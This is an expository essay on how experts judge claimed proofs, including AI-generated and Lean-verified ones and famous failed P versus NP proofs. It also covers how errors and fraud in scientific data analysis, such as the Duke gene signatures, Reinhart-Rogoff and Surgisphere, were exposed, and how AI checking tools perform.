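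DeMillo and Lipton renewed the argument in November 2026, shortly before the Riemann proof. They say that producing a proof with AI now takes almost no effort, while the attention needed to read one is as scarce as ever. They think OpenAI's 722 manuscripts leave mathematicians with the work of deciding which ones matter. A verdict from Lean gives the reader a single bit of information, and they don't think an unreadable proof functions as a proof. They would put the burden on the producer, so a company that has solved an important problem should present the solution at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, which accepts all reasonable abstracts, and send someone who can answer questions.

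The imbalance in effort that DeMillo and Lipton describe is real for a manuscript without code, but it is much smaller for a formal proof, because a computer checks the proof. The people who certified the Riemann proof only had to compare one line of Mathlib with the conjecture and run programs that others had written, instead of reading 17 million lines. DeMillo and Lipton also predicted that problems with definitions would keep formal provers from ever giving a clean result for truly interesting theorems, but the Riemann proof passed its checks a few days later.

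The social process also protects readers less well than DeMillo and Lipton suggest. Mathematicians took eleven years to find the error in Kempe's proof and fifty-eight to find the one in Dulac's. DeMillo and Lipton answer that a wrong proof can still be valuable, and Heawood did get the five-color theorem out of Kempe's failed proof. That is a reason to read interesting proofs, but it does not help someone who needs to know whether a theorem is true.

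Their point about understanding is harder to answer. Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that academic mathematics is mainly about understanding, and that people who lack it cannot work out which questions to ask. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the Riemann proof with the help of three AI systems. His 265-page draft of November 22 reduces the theorem to thirteen hypotheses stated in ordinary mathematical language and proves none of them outright. Lean's checkers have verified the theorem, but as of that draft no one had written a complete explanation of why it is true.

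The Stanford mathematician Alessandro Masullo has written a 940-page manuscript on the same theorem without using AI. Number 10 reports that his colleague Brian Conrad has spent months reviewing it and that it is still undergoing major revision. If it succeeds, mathematicians may learn more from it than from Alpöge's code, even though they already know the theorem is true.

Supporters of Lean share some of these concerns. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues call for a large, coordinated effort to formalize mathematics but think that rushing it would probably do lasting damage. Benjamin Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) he calls this basically an appeal to authority, because he has not studied the proofs himself. Mathematicians rely on authority in the same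 way for most of the theorems they use. Someone who relies on a referee's report usually cannot see what the referee checked, but Friedman could download the Riemann proof and run the checkers again.

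## How experts sort claimed proofs of famous problems

Until recently, people who claimed to have solved a famous problem sent a manuscript, not a file that a computer could check. The manuscript often went to an expert who received many like it and had only minutes to decide whether to spend days looking for the mistake.

### The Fermat mail

In 1908 the Royal Society of Sciences in Göttingen announced a prize of 100,000 marks for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, using money Paul Wolfskehl had left in his will. MacTutor, a history of mathematics website, values the prize at about a million pounds in today's money. The rules put the burden of proof on the author. The society would consider only published work, and it would wait at least two years after publication so that other mathematicians could object.

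People sent in manuscripts anyway, 621 in the first year. Times Higher Education puts the total at more than 5,000. Paulo Ribenboim's *The Early History of Fermat's Last Theorem* prints a letter from F. Schlichting, the assistant who had to answer them in 1974. Schlichting wrote that the academy's secretary returned complete nonsense at once and passed on anything that looked like mathematics. One man sent half of his proof and wanted 1,000 marks for the rest.

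Edmund Landau, who ran the Göttingen mathematics department from 1909 to 1934, answered people who sent in proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem with printed cards that had blanks for the page and line of the first mistake. According to Simon Singh's book on the theorem, excerpted in *Wolfskehl Prize*, Landau gave each new proof to a student, who filled in the blanks. The student could stop reading at the first serious mistake, because a proof that depends on a false step fails regardless of what follows.

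The journal *Archiv der Mathematik und Physik* had three mathematicians examine claimed proofs and publish the errors. Lipke (1912), in *Shorter Notices*, reports that all 111 they had discussed by then were wrong. Most of the errors were of ten types, such as reasoning in a circle or assuming without proof that a complicated fraction was a whole number.

A few authors offered rewards for finding errors in their proofs. One offered £100 for the first definite error in his "bare hands" proof. He reports in *Prizewinning duo* (Times Higher Education, 1996) that Richard Lewin won the money by showing numerically that one of the lemmas was false.

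People who claim to trisect angles are easier to answer. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that no construction with a straightedge and compass can divide every angle into three equal parts. The American mathematician Underwood Dudley, who collected hundreds of attempts, advised colleagues to calculate a construction's error instead of arguing about its steps. One popular method draws a line across the angle and divides the line into three equal parts. For an angle of 60 degrees, this gives a middle part of about 21.8 degrees and outer parts of about 19.1.

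The P versus NP problem is whether P, the class of problems a computer can solve quickly, is the same as NP, the class of problems whose solutions it can check quickly. The computer scientist Gerhard Woeginger listed 116 claimed answers from 1986 to 2016. By his count, 61 claimed to prove that the two classes are equal and 49 that they are not. These conclusions contradict each other, so anyone could tell without reading the papers that at least 49 were wrong.

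### Ten minutes with a manuscript

In January 2008 Scott Aaronson, who studies the limits of computers, published *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong*, a list of quick tests. To avoid snobbery, he judges only the text, not who wrote it.

Several signs of a wrong proof concern presentation. The author may not have used TeX, the standard typesetting program for mathematics, may spend pages defining terms that every reader knows, or may promise a proof and end with "seems to work". These signs show whether the author belongs to the profession, which is related to being right but not the same. Aaronson thought the TeX test alone caught at least 60% of wrong breakthroughs, but he named two physicists, David Deutsch and Lov Grover, who had made real breakthroughs without using TeX.

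A claimed proof is also suspect if the author manipulates formulas without a new idea or ignores earlier work, because someone else would probably have found such a proof already. Its methods may also seem too weak for the problem, a test that Aaronson considers the hardest to apply, though often decisive. He imagines a friend in Boston who blindfolds you, drives you around for twenty minutes and says you are in Beijing. Even if you see signs in Chinese, you can't be in Beijing, because you never crossed an ocean.

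People can disagree about whether a proof's methods are strong enough for the problem. In 2002 three computer scientists in India used fairly elementary algebra to find a fast way to test whether a number is prime. One of Aaronson's readers said that their paper failed three of his tests. Aaronson disagreed, because he had seen a new idea in it and knew that earlier researchers had come very close. His judgment depended mostly on his knowledge of the field, and someone else applying the same list might have dismissed the paper.

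### What the barriers rule out

One of Aaronson's signs is a conflict with a known impossibility result. For P versus NP, researchers have proved that whole families of arguments cannot work, and they call these results barriers.

The first barrier is relativization. Suppose every program can consult the same magic reference book, which answers certain questions in a single step. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay described one book that would make P and NP equal and another that would make them different. Many standard arguments work whichever book the programs have. No such argument can settle whether P equals NP, because its conclusion would have to hold for both books.

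In the 1990s, Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found another barrier, which applies to what they called natural proofs. A natural proof shows that a problem is hard by finding a property that the problem has and no easy problem has. A computer must be able to test for this property quickly, and a large share of random functions must have it. The test would then distinguish random functions from the easily computed imitations that cryptographers use, which would break codes that most experts believe are secure. If those codes are secure, no proof of this type exists.

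A barrier rules out only arguments that meet its conditions. In 1988 Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser showed that when both computers can consult a certain reference book, a powerful but untrusted computer cannot always convince a weak one that a logical formula has no solution. Many people took this as a sign that the task was also impossible without the book. About a year later Fortnow and three colleagues showed that it is possible without the book. Their proof turns the formula into a polynomial, which does not work for programs that consult the book. An expert can therefore reasonably ask how a claimed proof avoids a known barrier, and the author may have an answer.

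### Would it also prove something false?

In a comment on *Deolalikar Responds To Issues About His P≠NP Proof* (Lipton, 2010), a reader tells of a young professor who phoned his former adviser, Serge Lang, in the middle of the night with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Lang asked which properties of the zeta function the proof used. He then said that another function had all of those properties but did not satisfy the hypothesis, so the proof had to contain a mistake.

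Lang was using the proves-too-much test, which sometimes also helps locate the flaw. *Readers Fault One-Page Proof of Fermat* discusses an argument that assumes xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ and writes x = y + a and z = y + b. It follows that y + b divides a certain expression F(y). The proof's author concludes that F(−b) must be 0, finds that it is not, and declares a contradiction.

One reader noticed that the proof would also work when n is 2, which can't be right because 4² + 3² = 5². In this example, y = 3, a = 1, b = 2 and F(y) = −3y − 1. The number y + b = 5 divides F(3) = −10, but F(−2) is 5, not 0. The author had used a rule about dividing one polynomial by another, but had shown only that one number divides another.

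### Deolalikar's week

In early August 2010 Vinay Deolalikar, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, emailed a group of experts a claimed 102-page proof that P and NP are different. The problem carried a $1 million prize. Stephen Cook, who had helped formulate it in 1971, forwarded the paper as a "relatively serious claim", according to *Origin of the Buzz* (2010). In *A Proof That P Is Not Equal To NP*, Lipton (2010) wrote that Deolalikar plainly knew the literature and the obstacles. His combination of logic with ideas from statistical physics also looked new. But he had worked without telling anyone and had kept technical details to a minimum.

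Aaronson bet $200,000 against the proof. A reader of his post *Putting my money where my mouth isn't* (Aaronson, 2010) worked out that he must think the proof had only a fraction of a percent chance of being right, because even at 1% he would lose $2,000 on average. Another skeptic said on the blog Computational Complexity (2010) that he had doubted the proof because nobody had made progress on the problem before, but he was not sure this was a valid reason.

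Deolalikar's paper was about satisfiability problems, which ask whether some choice of true or false for each variable meets a list of conditions. In k-SAT, each condition requires at least one of k things to be true, such as "Ann comes or Bob does not" in 2-SAT. A computer can solve 2-SAT quickly, but it can solve 3-SAT and versions with larger k quickly only if P equals NP. In XORSAT, each condition sets whether the number of true items in a group is odd or even. A computer can solve XORSAT quickly by eliminating one variable at a time, as in school algebra.

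When k is 9 or more, the solutions of suitably chosen random k-SAT problems form many clusters that are far apart. Deolalikar argued that describing such a set of solutions takes more independent parameters than any fast algorithm can supply. Avi Wigderson, Ryan Williams and others asked why the same argument would not make 2-SAT hard, since fast algorithms can solve it. XORSAT was a more serious difficulty for his argument because it can also be solved quickly, and its solutions form clusters too.

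Deolalikar replied that XORSAT has a short description because its equations are linear. Critics pointed out that k-SAT might also have an undiscovered short description, so he was assuming what he had to prove. Terence Tao compared the objection to finding that a newly designed car would run just as well on tap water. He compared Deolalikar's answer to saying that everyone knows cars cannot run on water. A commenter on Aaronson's 2008 list had heard the same defense from another author, who insisted that his lemma did not apply to 2-SAT because 2-SAT has a fast algorithm.

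Williams had an even simpler objection, which Lipton and Regan (2010), in *The P≠NP "Proof" Is One Week Old*, explain. Take the formula

(x or y) and (not-x or z),

which is true when x and z are true and y is false. Now swap x with not-x and z with not-z everywhere, which gives

(not-x or y) and (x or not-z).

Anyone who knows a solution to a formula, however hard it was to find, can replace each variable that the solution sets to true with its negation. Setting every variable to false makes the new formula true, so an algorithm that tries "all false" will solve it. The new formula's solutions are a mirror image of the old ones, with the same number of clusters and the same distances between them. The shape of the solution set therefore cannot by itself make a problem hard.

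None of this showed which line of the paper was wrong. On August 12, *Fatal Flaws in Deolalikar's Proof?* (Lipton, 2010) presented a letter from Neil Immerman, an expert on the logic Deolalikar had used. This logic describes a fast algorithm as a series of stages, and Deolalikar needed each stage to depend only on a small neighborhood of each variable. On page 67 he had argued that the order of the variables does not affect the stages because it does not affect the final answer.

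Immerman replied that it can affect the stages in between. An algorithm given only which variable comes next can double its reach at each stage, so after ten stages it has worked out the order of a thousand variables. Deolalikar had also assumed that he could do without relations between several elements at once. This excluded some fast algorithms, so the class he had studied was smaller than P. Urquhart (2010), in *P NP buzz*, notes that Albert Atserias, Anuj Dawar and Steven Lindell had already raised very similar objections.

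Deolalikar answered that he did not need the faulty part. Two days after Immerman's letter appeared, Tao identified what he considered the fundamental mistake. Some sets of solutions have a short description in terms of the original variables, while others have one only if extra variables are allowed, such as an algorithm's intermediate results. A fast algorithm guarantees only the second kind of description, but Deolalikar hoped to prove something about k-SAT that concerned, at best, the first. In the crucial argument on pages 99–100, he referred to "the variables" without specifying which ones. Tao thought Deolalikar would probably have found the problem himself if he had written down a precise definition.

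People knew from the outside objections that a step was faulty, and specialists found it within about a week. Finding it took enormous attention. Lipton wrote after the first few days that nobody could keep up the pace, and most people who claim a proof will never get free help from Tao and Immerman. The Computational Complexity blog gave Deolalikar until August 26 to retract the claim or fix every flaw. *Quick tests for checking whether a new math result is plausible* (2011) says that he had still not released a corrected draft the following June.

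Norbert Blum of the University of Bonn released another claimed proof that P and NP are different in August 2017. He started from Razborov's method for circuits without NOT gates and claimed to extend it to all circuits. Slashdot's *Mathematicians Race To Debunk German Man Who Claimed To Solve* reports that Aaronson bet another $200,000 and that Razborov raised an objection. Readers then found that Blum's argument would imply that a function discovered by Éva Tardos is hard to compute, although it has a fast algorithm. Blum's paper was precise enough for readers to check the argument against this function directly, and he withdrew his claim before the end of the month.

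### Correct proofs that experts doubted

In 1952 Kurt Heegner, a radio engineer with no university post, published a solution to a problem posed by Carl Friedrich Gauss. Gauss had found nine number systems of a certain type in which numbers factor into primes in only one way, and Heegner proved that there is no tenth. Mathematicians rejected his paper mainly because he quoted a result they knew was wrong, although he never used it in the proof. In 1967, two years after Heegner died, Harold Stark published a proof that mathematicians accepted. He and others then went back to Heegner's proof and found that it was essentially right.

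A reader with a Landau card might well have written down the page of the false quotation and stopped reading, but the first mistake in a paper is fatal only if the conclusion depends on it.

Louis de Branges of Purdue University had announced wrong proofs before he claimed in 1984 to have proved the Bieberbach conjecture, which limits how large the coefficients can be in the power series of certain functions. Few American experts wanted to read his proof, which was part of a manuscript several hundred pages long. His record was a fair reason to doubt him, but experts could not tell from it whether this proof was wrong. A colleague, Walter Gautschi, tested a key inequality on a computer, and Richard Askey recognized it as one that he and George Gasper had already proved. De Branges then took the proof to Leningrad, where members of a seminar worked through it with him for weeks, confirmed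 it, and helped him reduce it to a short paper.

In April 2013, Yitang Zhang, a little-known lecturer at the University of New Hampshire, sent the *Annals of Mathematics* a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. The journal accepted the paper in about five weeks. Zhang wrote clearly, started from a method that experts knew well, and got past the exact point where they had been stuck. The paper passed most of Aaronson's tests, though an editor who judged by reputation might have put it aside.

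### How many true proofs do the shortcuts lose?

Rejecting every Fermat manuscript unread would almost never have been a mistake. The best evidence comes from the *Archiv*, whose reviewers identified the error in each of 111 proofs. If even 3% of such proofs had been correct, the chance of finding no correct proof among 111 would have been only about 3%.

This does not show what fraction of correct proofs the shortcuts reject. Suppose 10,000 people claim to have solved famous problems and ten are right. An expert's quick tests pass 90% of the correct proofs and 2% of the wrong ones. The expert then has to read about 209 papers, nine of them correct. Only one of the roughly 9,800 rejected papers is correct, so each rejection is almost certainly justified, but that one paper is a tenth of all the correct proofs.

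Nobody knows how often experts dismiss correct proofs. They took about fifteen years to accept Heegner's proof and a few months to accept de Branges's, but they promptly considered the proofs by Zhang and the Indian computer scientists. We know about Heegner's case only because someone else solved the problem and people reread his paper. A correct proof that experts dismissed and nobody reread would not appear in any count.

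Experts can, with little effort, reduce the loss from wrongly rejecting a correct proof by making their rejections easy to reverse. Aaronson said that if Blum's proof survived, people could come back and call him a closed-minded fool. An expert who says "I have not found your mistake, but I will not read further unless you explain why this does not also apply to 2-SAT" leaves the author with something to do, unlike one who invents a mistake to end the correspondence.

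### When a chatbot writes the paper

Anyone can now ask a chatbot for a neatly typeset paper with recent references and a section on barriers. If the TeX test used to remove 60% of wrong papers, then without it two and a half times as many reach the next test. Tests of the method still work, because even a neatly typeset paper has to explain why its proof applies to 3-SAT but not to 2-SAT.

Some bad proofs can be refuted without a chatbot or an expert. *Fermat's Last Theorem (3 Lines Way)* appeared on a Cambridge preprint site in August 2026, and a reader pointed out that it assumed a sum of positive and negative terms could not be zero.

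Experts also can no longer assume that nearly all such claims are false. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts outnumbered the submissions Göttingen received in the first year, but many contained correct proofs, and an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed. Asking for Lean code is now a reasonable first response to an author with access to a strong model.

Archives and forums have mostly put more of the burden on authors. In October 2025 arXiv, the main archive for papers in mathematics and computer science, said its computer science section would take review articles and position papers only after peer review, because chatbots had made them so easy to produce. Since January 2026, a university email address is no longer enough to qualify a first-time author to submit to arXiv, and new authors generally need an established author's endorsement. The discussion forum LessWrong adopted rules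 against unedited chatbot writing in 2025.

Some journals already had strict rules. Mathematical Sciences Publishers' *About submissions dealing with important open problems* requires anyone who claims to have proved a famous conjecture to mail in a letter in which a mathematics professor at a research university, who is not an author, certifies that the proof is correct. This saves the editors much work, but an outsider such as Heegner would have had to find a professor willing to sign.

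*ProofForum* (Trombetti, 2026) introduces a public site where people can post AI-written proofs, find gaps in them, repair them and say which ones they believe. Marco Trombetti, a mathematician in Naples, wants mathematicians to get credit for checking proofs. That would be a change, because the profession gives its best jobs to the people who prove the hardest theorems, as Bessis (2026) complains in *The fall of the theorem economy*. Trombetti has posted several AI-written solutions to algebra problems without checking every detail himself, so other people will have to volunteer to check them.

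## Errors and fraud hidden in scientific data analysis

A scientific paper based on data usually shows only the final results. To produce them, researchers collect measurements, discard some, combine the rest and write code to do the calculations. Readers who see only the final tables cannot check these steps, whereas a mathematician who distrusts a proof can at least read it.

The hidden steps in an analysis may contain an honest mistake, such as a spreadsheet formula that misses the last rows, or someone may have invented or altered the data. The analyst may also have made reasonable choices that another competent analyst would have made differently. Readers often cannot tell from the final tables which of these happened.

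### The Duke gene signatures

In 2006 Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke University announced a way to predict which chemotherapy drugs would help a cancer patient. They compared laboratory cell lines that were sensitive to a drug with lines that resisted it, and picked out the genes whose activity differed most. These genes were the drug's "signature", which they then looked for in patients' tumors.

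Doctors at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston wanted to use the method and asked two statisticians there, Baggerly and Coombes, to examine it. The two worked backward from the published figures and gene lists to find out what the Duke team must have done, as they explain in *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines* (2009).

The published signature for the drug cisplatin did not separate sensitive cell lines from resistant ones because Duke's gene list was off by one row. When the two statisticians replaced each gene with the one in the next row of the data table, the groups separated clearly, and Duke's own software reproduced the published figure exactly. This correction accounted for 41 of the 45 entries. The Duke team had cited the other four as evidence that the signature made biological sense, because those genes help cells repair DNA. The software had not selected those four,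 and two of them were not on the chips that supplied the data.

The Duke team reported testing its predictions for the drug doxorubicin on 122 leukemia samples, 23 sensitive and 99 resistant. The source data had 94 sensitive and 28 resistant, which suggested that someone had swapped the labels. Only 84 of the 122 samples were distinct, and one appeared four times, labeled sensitive once and resistant three times. The labels for another drug, pemetrexed, were also reversed, so a test that otherwise worked would have recommended it to the patients it was least likely to help.

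These simple mistakes were hard to see. A doctor who knows that a high reading on a familiar blood test is a bad sign would soon notice if the labels were swapped. Nobody has such intuitions about 45 genes at once, and a list of the wrong 45 looks as plausible as the right one. When Baggerly and Coombes repeated the procedure without the errors, its predictions were no better than chance.

### Why the Duke trials continued

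Duke was already using the signatures to choose treatments. Three trials that began in 2007 and 2008 enrolled 127 patients, according to *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012), a report by an Institute of Medicine committee that examined the case.

*Nature Medicine* published the statisticians' first criticisms in November 2007, with a reply from Potti and Nevins, who said nearly all the errors were clerical and did not affect the tests. The journal rejected a second letter, and two other journals rejected letters about related papers. Duke's leaders thought the dispute was about obscure statistical methods. The full reconstruction appeared in a statistics journal in September 2009, nearly three years after the statisticians first wrote to Duke.

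The National Cancer Institute (NCI) then asked Duke to re-examine the work. Duke suspended the trials and hired two outside statisticians to review the work. In November Baggerly sent Duke a report showing that all the validation samples in some newly posted data had the wrong labels. Nevins asked Duke's leaders to keep the report from the reviewers, and the leaders withheld it because they feared it would bias the review. The reviewers endorsed the method, although they could not find a description detailed enough to replicate it. Duke restarted the trials in early 2010. The Institute of Medicine estimated that a thorough review would have taken four to six weeks of intensive work.

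Lisa McShane, an NCI statistician, obtained the cisplatin data and code in 2010, after the institute found that it was partly funding one of the trials. She could not reproduce the results, and in June the NCI told Duke to find the original data. The trials were still running on July 16, when the newsletter *The Cancer Letter* reported that Potti had misstated his credentials. Duke suspended the trials a week later and never restarted them. The Duke Chronicle's *IOM promotes ‘roadmap’ for genomics research* (2012) also credits the inquiry into Potti's credentials with prompting the new scrutiny that exposed the central problems. Checking a résumé takes much less expertise than checking a gene signature, though McShane's work would probably have ended the trials eventually.

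Duke then compared the team's data with the original sources. In one set of 133 breast cancer patients, 24 had the wrong outcome recorded. Twelve patients who responded were listed as non-responders and 12 non-responders were listed as responders, so the totals of 34 responders and 99 non-responders still matched the source. The test seemed to be confirmed by the corrupted data but not by the correct data. In 2015 the US Office of Research Integrity found that Potti had committed research misconduct, which he neither admitted nor denied.

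Duke also contacted 162 of Potti's coauthors about 40 papers. None of the coauthors had asked for a retraction before Duke contacted them, yet about two-thirds of the papers needed full or partial retraction. Each coauthor had presumably trusted whoever handled the data.

The Institute of Medicine recommended that researchers release their data and code, and that they finalize every detail of a test before validating it on new samples and using it to treat patients. According to the Research Advocacy Network's *IOM Report*, it also wanted funders to have the power to investigate research they support, and journals to try harder to resolve alleged errors. Duke adopted a "digital lockbox" that tracks changes to genomic data. Such a record could have exposed the 24 wrong outcomes, which nobody could have found by checking the totals.

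### The missing rows

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that rich countries' economies shrank by an average of 0.1% a year when public debt exceeded 90% of national income. Politicians in the United States and Europe cited the paper to support spending cuts. Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013) could not reproduce the figure from the data that Reinhart and Rogoff had put online. Reinhart and Rogoff sent them the working spreadsheet on April 4, 2013, and eleven days later the three posted their critique, *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*

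A formula in Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of 30 to 49, which left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. This error became famous, but it had little effect by itself. They had also left out some early postwar years for three countries, and gave each country equal weight no matter how many years it spent deep in debt. The table gives average growth for the high-debt group, starting with the critics' calculation.

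| Calculation | Average growth |
|---|---|
| All the data, each year counted equally | 2.2% |
| Spreadsheet error only | 1.9% |
| Omitted years only | 1.9% |
| Countries counted equally only | 1.9% |
| Omitted years and countries counted equally | 0.3% |
| All three | 0.0% |
| All three, plus a copying slip | −0.1% |

Most of the error came from New Zealand. Without the omitted years, it had only one year of high debt, 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%, which someone miscopied as 7.9%. Average growth in the seven countries left in the group was 2.9, 2.4, 1.0, 0.7, −7.9, 2.4 and −2.0%, for an overall average of about −0.1%. Without New Zealand, the average would have been 1.2%. Anyone who tested the three problems separately would have thought each one minor, just as a reader of Kempe's proof could find nothing wrong with either color swap by itself.

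Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the spreadsheet error but disputed the other two criticisms, according to CNNMoney's *Reinhart & Rogoff respond to Herndon, Ash and Pollin critique*. The weighting is partly a matter of judgment. Herndon and colleagues acknowledge that neighboring years are too similar for Britain's 19 years of high debt to count as 19 separate pieces of evidence. But giving one bad year in New Zealand the same weight as all 19 British years is hard to defend.

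### Twenty-nine answers to one question

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) measured how much such judgments matter by giving 29 teams the same data and asking whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. The teams answered with odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and 2 means that the odds of a red card are twice as high for darker-skinned players. Their answers ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not.

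The teams adjusted for 21 different combinations of other factors. Neither their expertise nor their prior beliefs explained much of the differences in their results. If only one team had published its analysis, a critic could have searched it for years without finding an error, because there might have been none. A dishonest researcher could run all 29 analyses and publish the one with the most convenient result. Researchers can guard against this by registering their analysis plan before they see the data, or by reporting many reasonable analyses.

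Balazs Aczel and colleagues have since had more than 450 researchers reanalyze data from 100 published papers, which avoids relying on a single dataset that might be unusual. *Same Data, Divergent Results* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) summarizes their findings. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave an effect within 0.05 standard deviations of the original, but 74% reached the same conclusion. Most of the rest were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. The average effect fell from 0.73 in the original papers to 0.49 in the reanalyses. So a reader can usually trust the direction of a published effect more than its size, at least as a summary of the original data.

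### Data that nobody else could see

In May 2020 *The Lancet* published a study of more than 96,000 COVID-19 patients. It linked the drug hydroxychloroquine to a higher risk of death, and the World Health Organization paused trials of the drug in response (NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service, *Authors retract Lancet study indicating hydroxychloroquine was linked with higher death rates*). The data came from Surgisphere, a small company run by one of the study's authors, Sapan Desai.

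Critics could not inspect the data, but they could compare the published totals with public records. *The Guardian* noticed that the hydroxychloroquine study counted 73 deaths in Australian hospitals by a date when the whole country had recorded 67. Surgisphere said it had mistakenly put an Asian hospital in the Australian group. More than 100 clinicians and scientists signed an open letter asking for independent validation, according to CIDRAP's *Authors retract controversial hydroxychloroquine study*.

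The other three authors arranged a review. In *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19*, Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel (2020) explain that Surgisphere refused to give the reviewers the full dataset, saying this would breach its agreements with clients. They retracted the paper two weeks after it appeared. Nobody had to prove the data false, because the authors accepted that they could not vouch for data they had been unable to check. Duke's critics had to spend years on their case partly because Duke left the burden of proof on them.

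A paper on AI won wide trust in the same way. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics student at MIT, posted what he described as a study of 1,018 scientists at an unnamed American company. He reported that an AI tool had helped them discover 44% more materials, file 39% more patents and build 17% more prototypes. Two leading MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised the work in the press. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists a March 2025 Congressional Research Service report among the documents connected with the paper.

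The BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, by a materials scientist, lists warning signs in a paper about a company's trial of AI for materials discovery. Few companies employ as many people to discover materials as the paper described, and hardly any divide them so evenly among metals, biomaterials and other types. A company was also unlikely to run such an elaborate trial and then give the results to a first-year student. Every analysis gave a clean result, even a comparison of crystal structures that made little sense across such different materials. Most of the paper's readers were economists, who would not have known this. The blogger had not opened the paper when it came out because its conclusion seemed unsurprising.

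Acemoglu and Autor eventually took their concerns to MIT. In May 2025 MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had no confidence in the data or the research and wanted the paper withdrawn. It declined to disclose what its review had found, citing student privacy laws. Outsiders therefore know not to rely on the paper, but have no official account of what was wrong with it.

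### Numbers that cannot be right

Readers can detect some errors without seeing the data. Suppose a paper reports that 20 people rated a film in whole numbers from 1 to 7 and that their average rating was 3.47. The 20 ratings must add up to a whole number, but 20 × 3.47 is 69.4. A total of 69 gives 3.45 and a total of 70 gives 3.50, so no set of 20 ratings averages 3.47.

Nick Brown and James Heathers named this test GRIM and applied it to psychology papers in 2016. Of the 71 papers they could test, 36 had at least one impossible average. They asked for the data behind 21 papers and received nine sets, each of which confirmed at least one error. An impossible average can come from an honest mistake. If one of the 20 people skipped the question, 19 ratings adding up to 66 would give 3.47, and only the reported number of people would be wrong. The test doesn't work for averages with two decimal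 places when there are more than 100 people, because every such average is then possible.

Statcheck, a program by Michèle Nuijten and Sacha Epskamp, looks for statistics that contradict each other. Psychologists usually report a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (which depend on the sample size) and a p-value (the chance of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect). The first two determine the third. If a paper reports a t statistic of 1.95 with 28 degrees of freedom and p = 0.04, the program recalculates p as about 0.06, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Nuijten and colleagues ran it on more than 250,000 p-values published between 1985 and 2013. Half the papers had at least one inconsistency, and one in eight had an error that may have changed a conclusion. In later tests, the program wrongly flagged no more than 4% of correct results.

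These checks are good at finding carelessness, but someone who invents a full dataset and computes the averages from it will pass them. The psychologists Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joseph Simmons, who write the blog Data Colada, look for signs of tampering in the data themselves. In 2021 they examined an experiment on whether drivers report their mileage more honestly if they sign the form at the top. Many people drive a moderate distance and few drive a very long one, but in this dataset every distance from 0 to 50,000 miles was about equally common, and nobody had driven further. Drivers also tend to round their mileage, but the second set of odometer readings had no excess of round numbers.

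Two years later the bloggers examined another experiment from the same paper. Excel files keep a hidden record of the order in which the program calculates formulas, and the record in this file indicated that someone had moved rows from one experimental group to another. Harvard concluded that Francesca Gino, one of the paper's authors, had committed misconduct, and it revoked her tenure in 2025. She denies committing misconduct. The bloggers could do this work only because they had the data files.

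### What data-sharing rules have achieved

For most older papers, nobody outside the original team has the files. Many journals now require authors to share data, and some also require code. Data alone may not be enough to reproduce a result. Baggerly and Coombes cite a check of 18 papers in *Nature Genetics*, which already required authors to deposit their raw data, and ten of them were impossible to reproduce even in principle.

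A large American program called SCORE has since tested research in the social and behavioral sciences. One part of it examined 600 papers published between 2009 and 2018, according to WesternU's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?* The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) and its project page report that where researchers could repeat the same analysis on the same data, they reproduced about half of the claims precisely and about three-quarters at least approximately. The Center adds that the results were better in journals that required data sharing, though this may be partly because such journals attract more careful authors.

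*What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) found that the steps from raw data to final dataset remain hard to check. Independent teams tried to reproduce 64 articles that the journal *Psychological Science* published in 2024 and 2025. Starting from the final, cleaned dataset, they fully reproduced 58.2% and failed completely with 9%. Starting from the raw data, they fully reproduced 28.4% and failed with 37.3%. Researchers had often shared the last step of their work without the code or instructions for the earlier steps, which is where the errors in the Duke data were.

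Reproducing a calculation does not show that its data are genuine, since anyone can rerun an analysis of invented numbers and get the same answer. Collecting new data provides an outside check. SCORE's replication teams did this, and *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%, depending on the definition of success, with a median of 49.3%. A failed replication may have an innocent cause, such as a small sample or a different population, so it seldom shows which step of the original study went wrong.

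### AI that looks for errors

Shared data and code also allow AI systems to check published results. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, had a language model rerun the published code and data for 4,452 economics articles. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 (78%) of the articles or their appendices. These can range from a rounding difference in an appendix to a wrong main result, so the share of articles whose conclusions are in doubt may be far lower.

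Other tools, such as the Black Spatula Project, read only the paper. The project is named after a 2024 study that warned about toxic flame retardants in black plastic kitchen utensils. The safe daily limit was 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight, or 420,000 nanograms for a 60-kilogram adult, but the study gave it as 42,000. Its estimate of a person's exposure, 34,700 nanograms, therefore seemed to be about 80% of the limit when it was really about 8%. Neither the authors nor the referees noticed the error, but a chatbot can find it in seconds.

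Such tools also raise false alarms. In 2025 the project's organizers put its false-alarm rate at about 10%. Brown examined 40 papers flagged by another tool, YesNoError, and found false alarms in 14. Later that year, Federico Bianchi and colleagues asked experts to check 316 mistakes that a newer AI checker had reported in AI papers. The experts confirmed 263, so 17% were false alarms.

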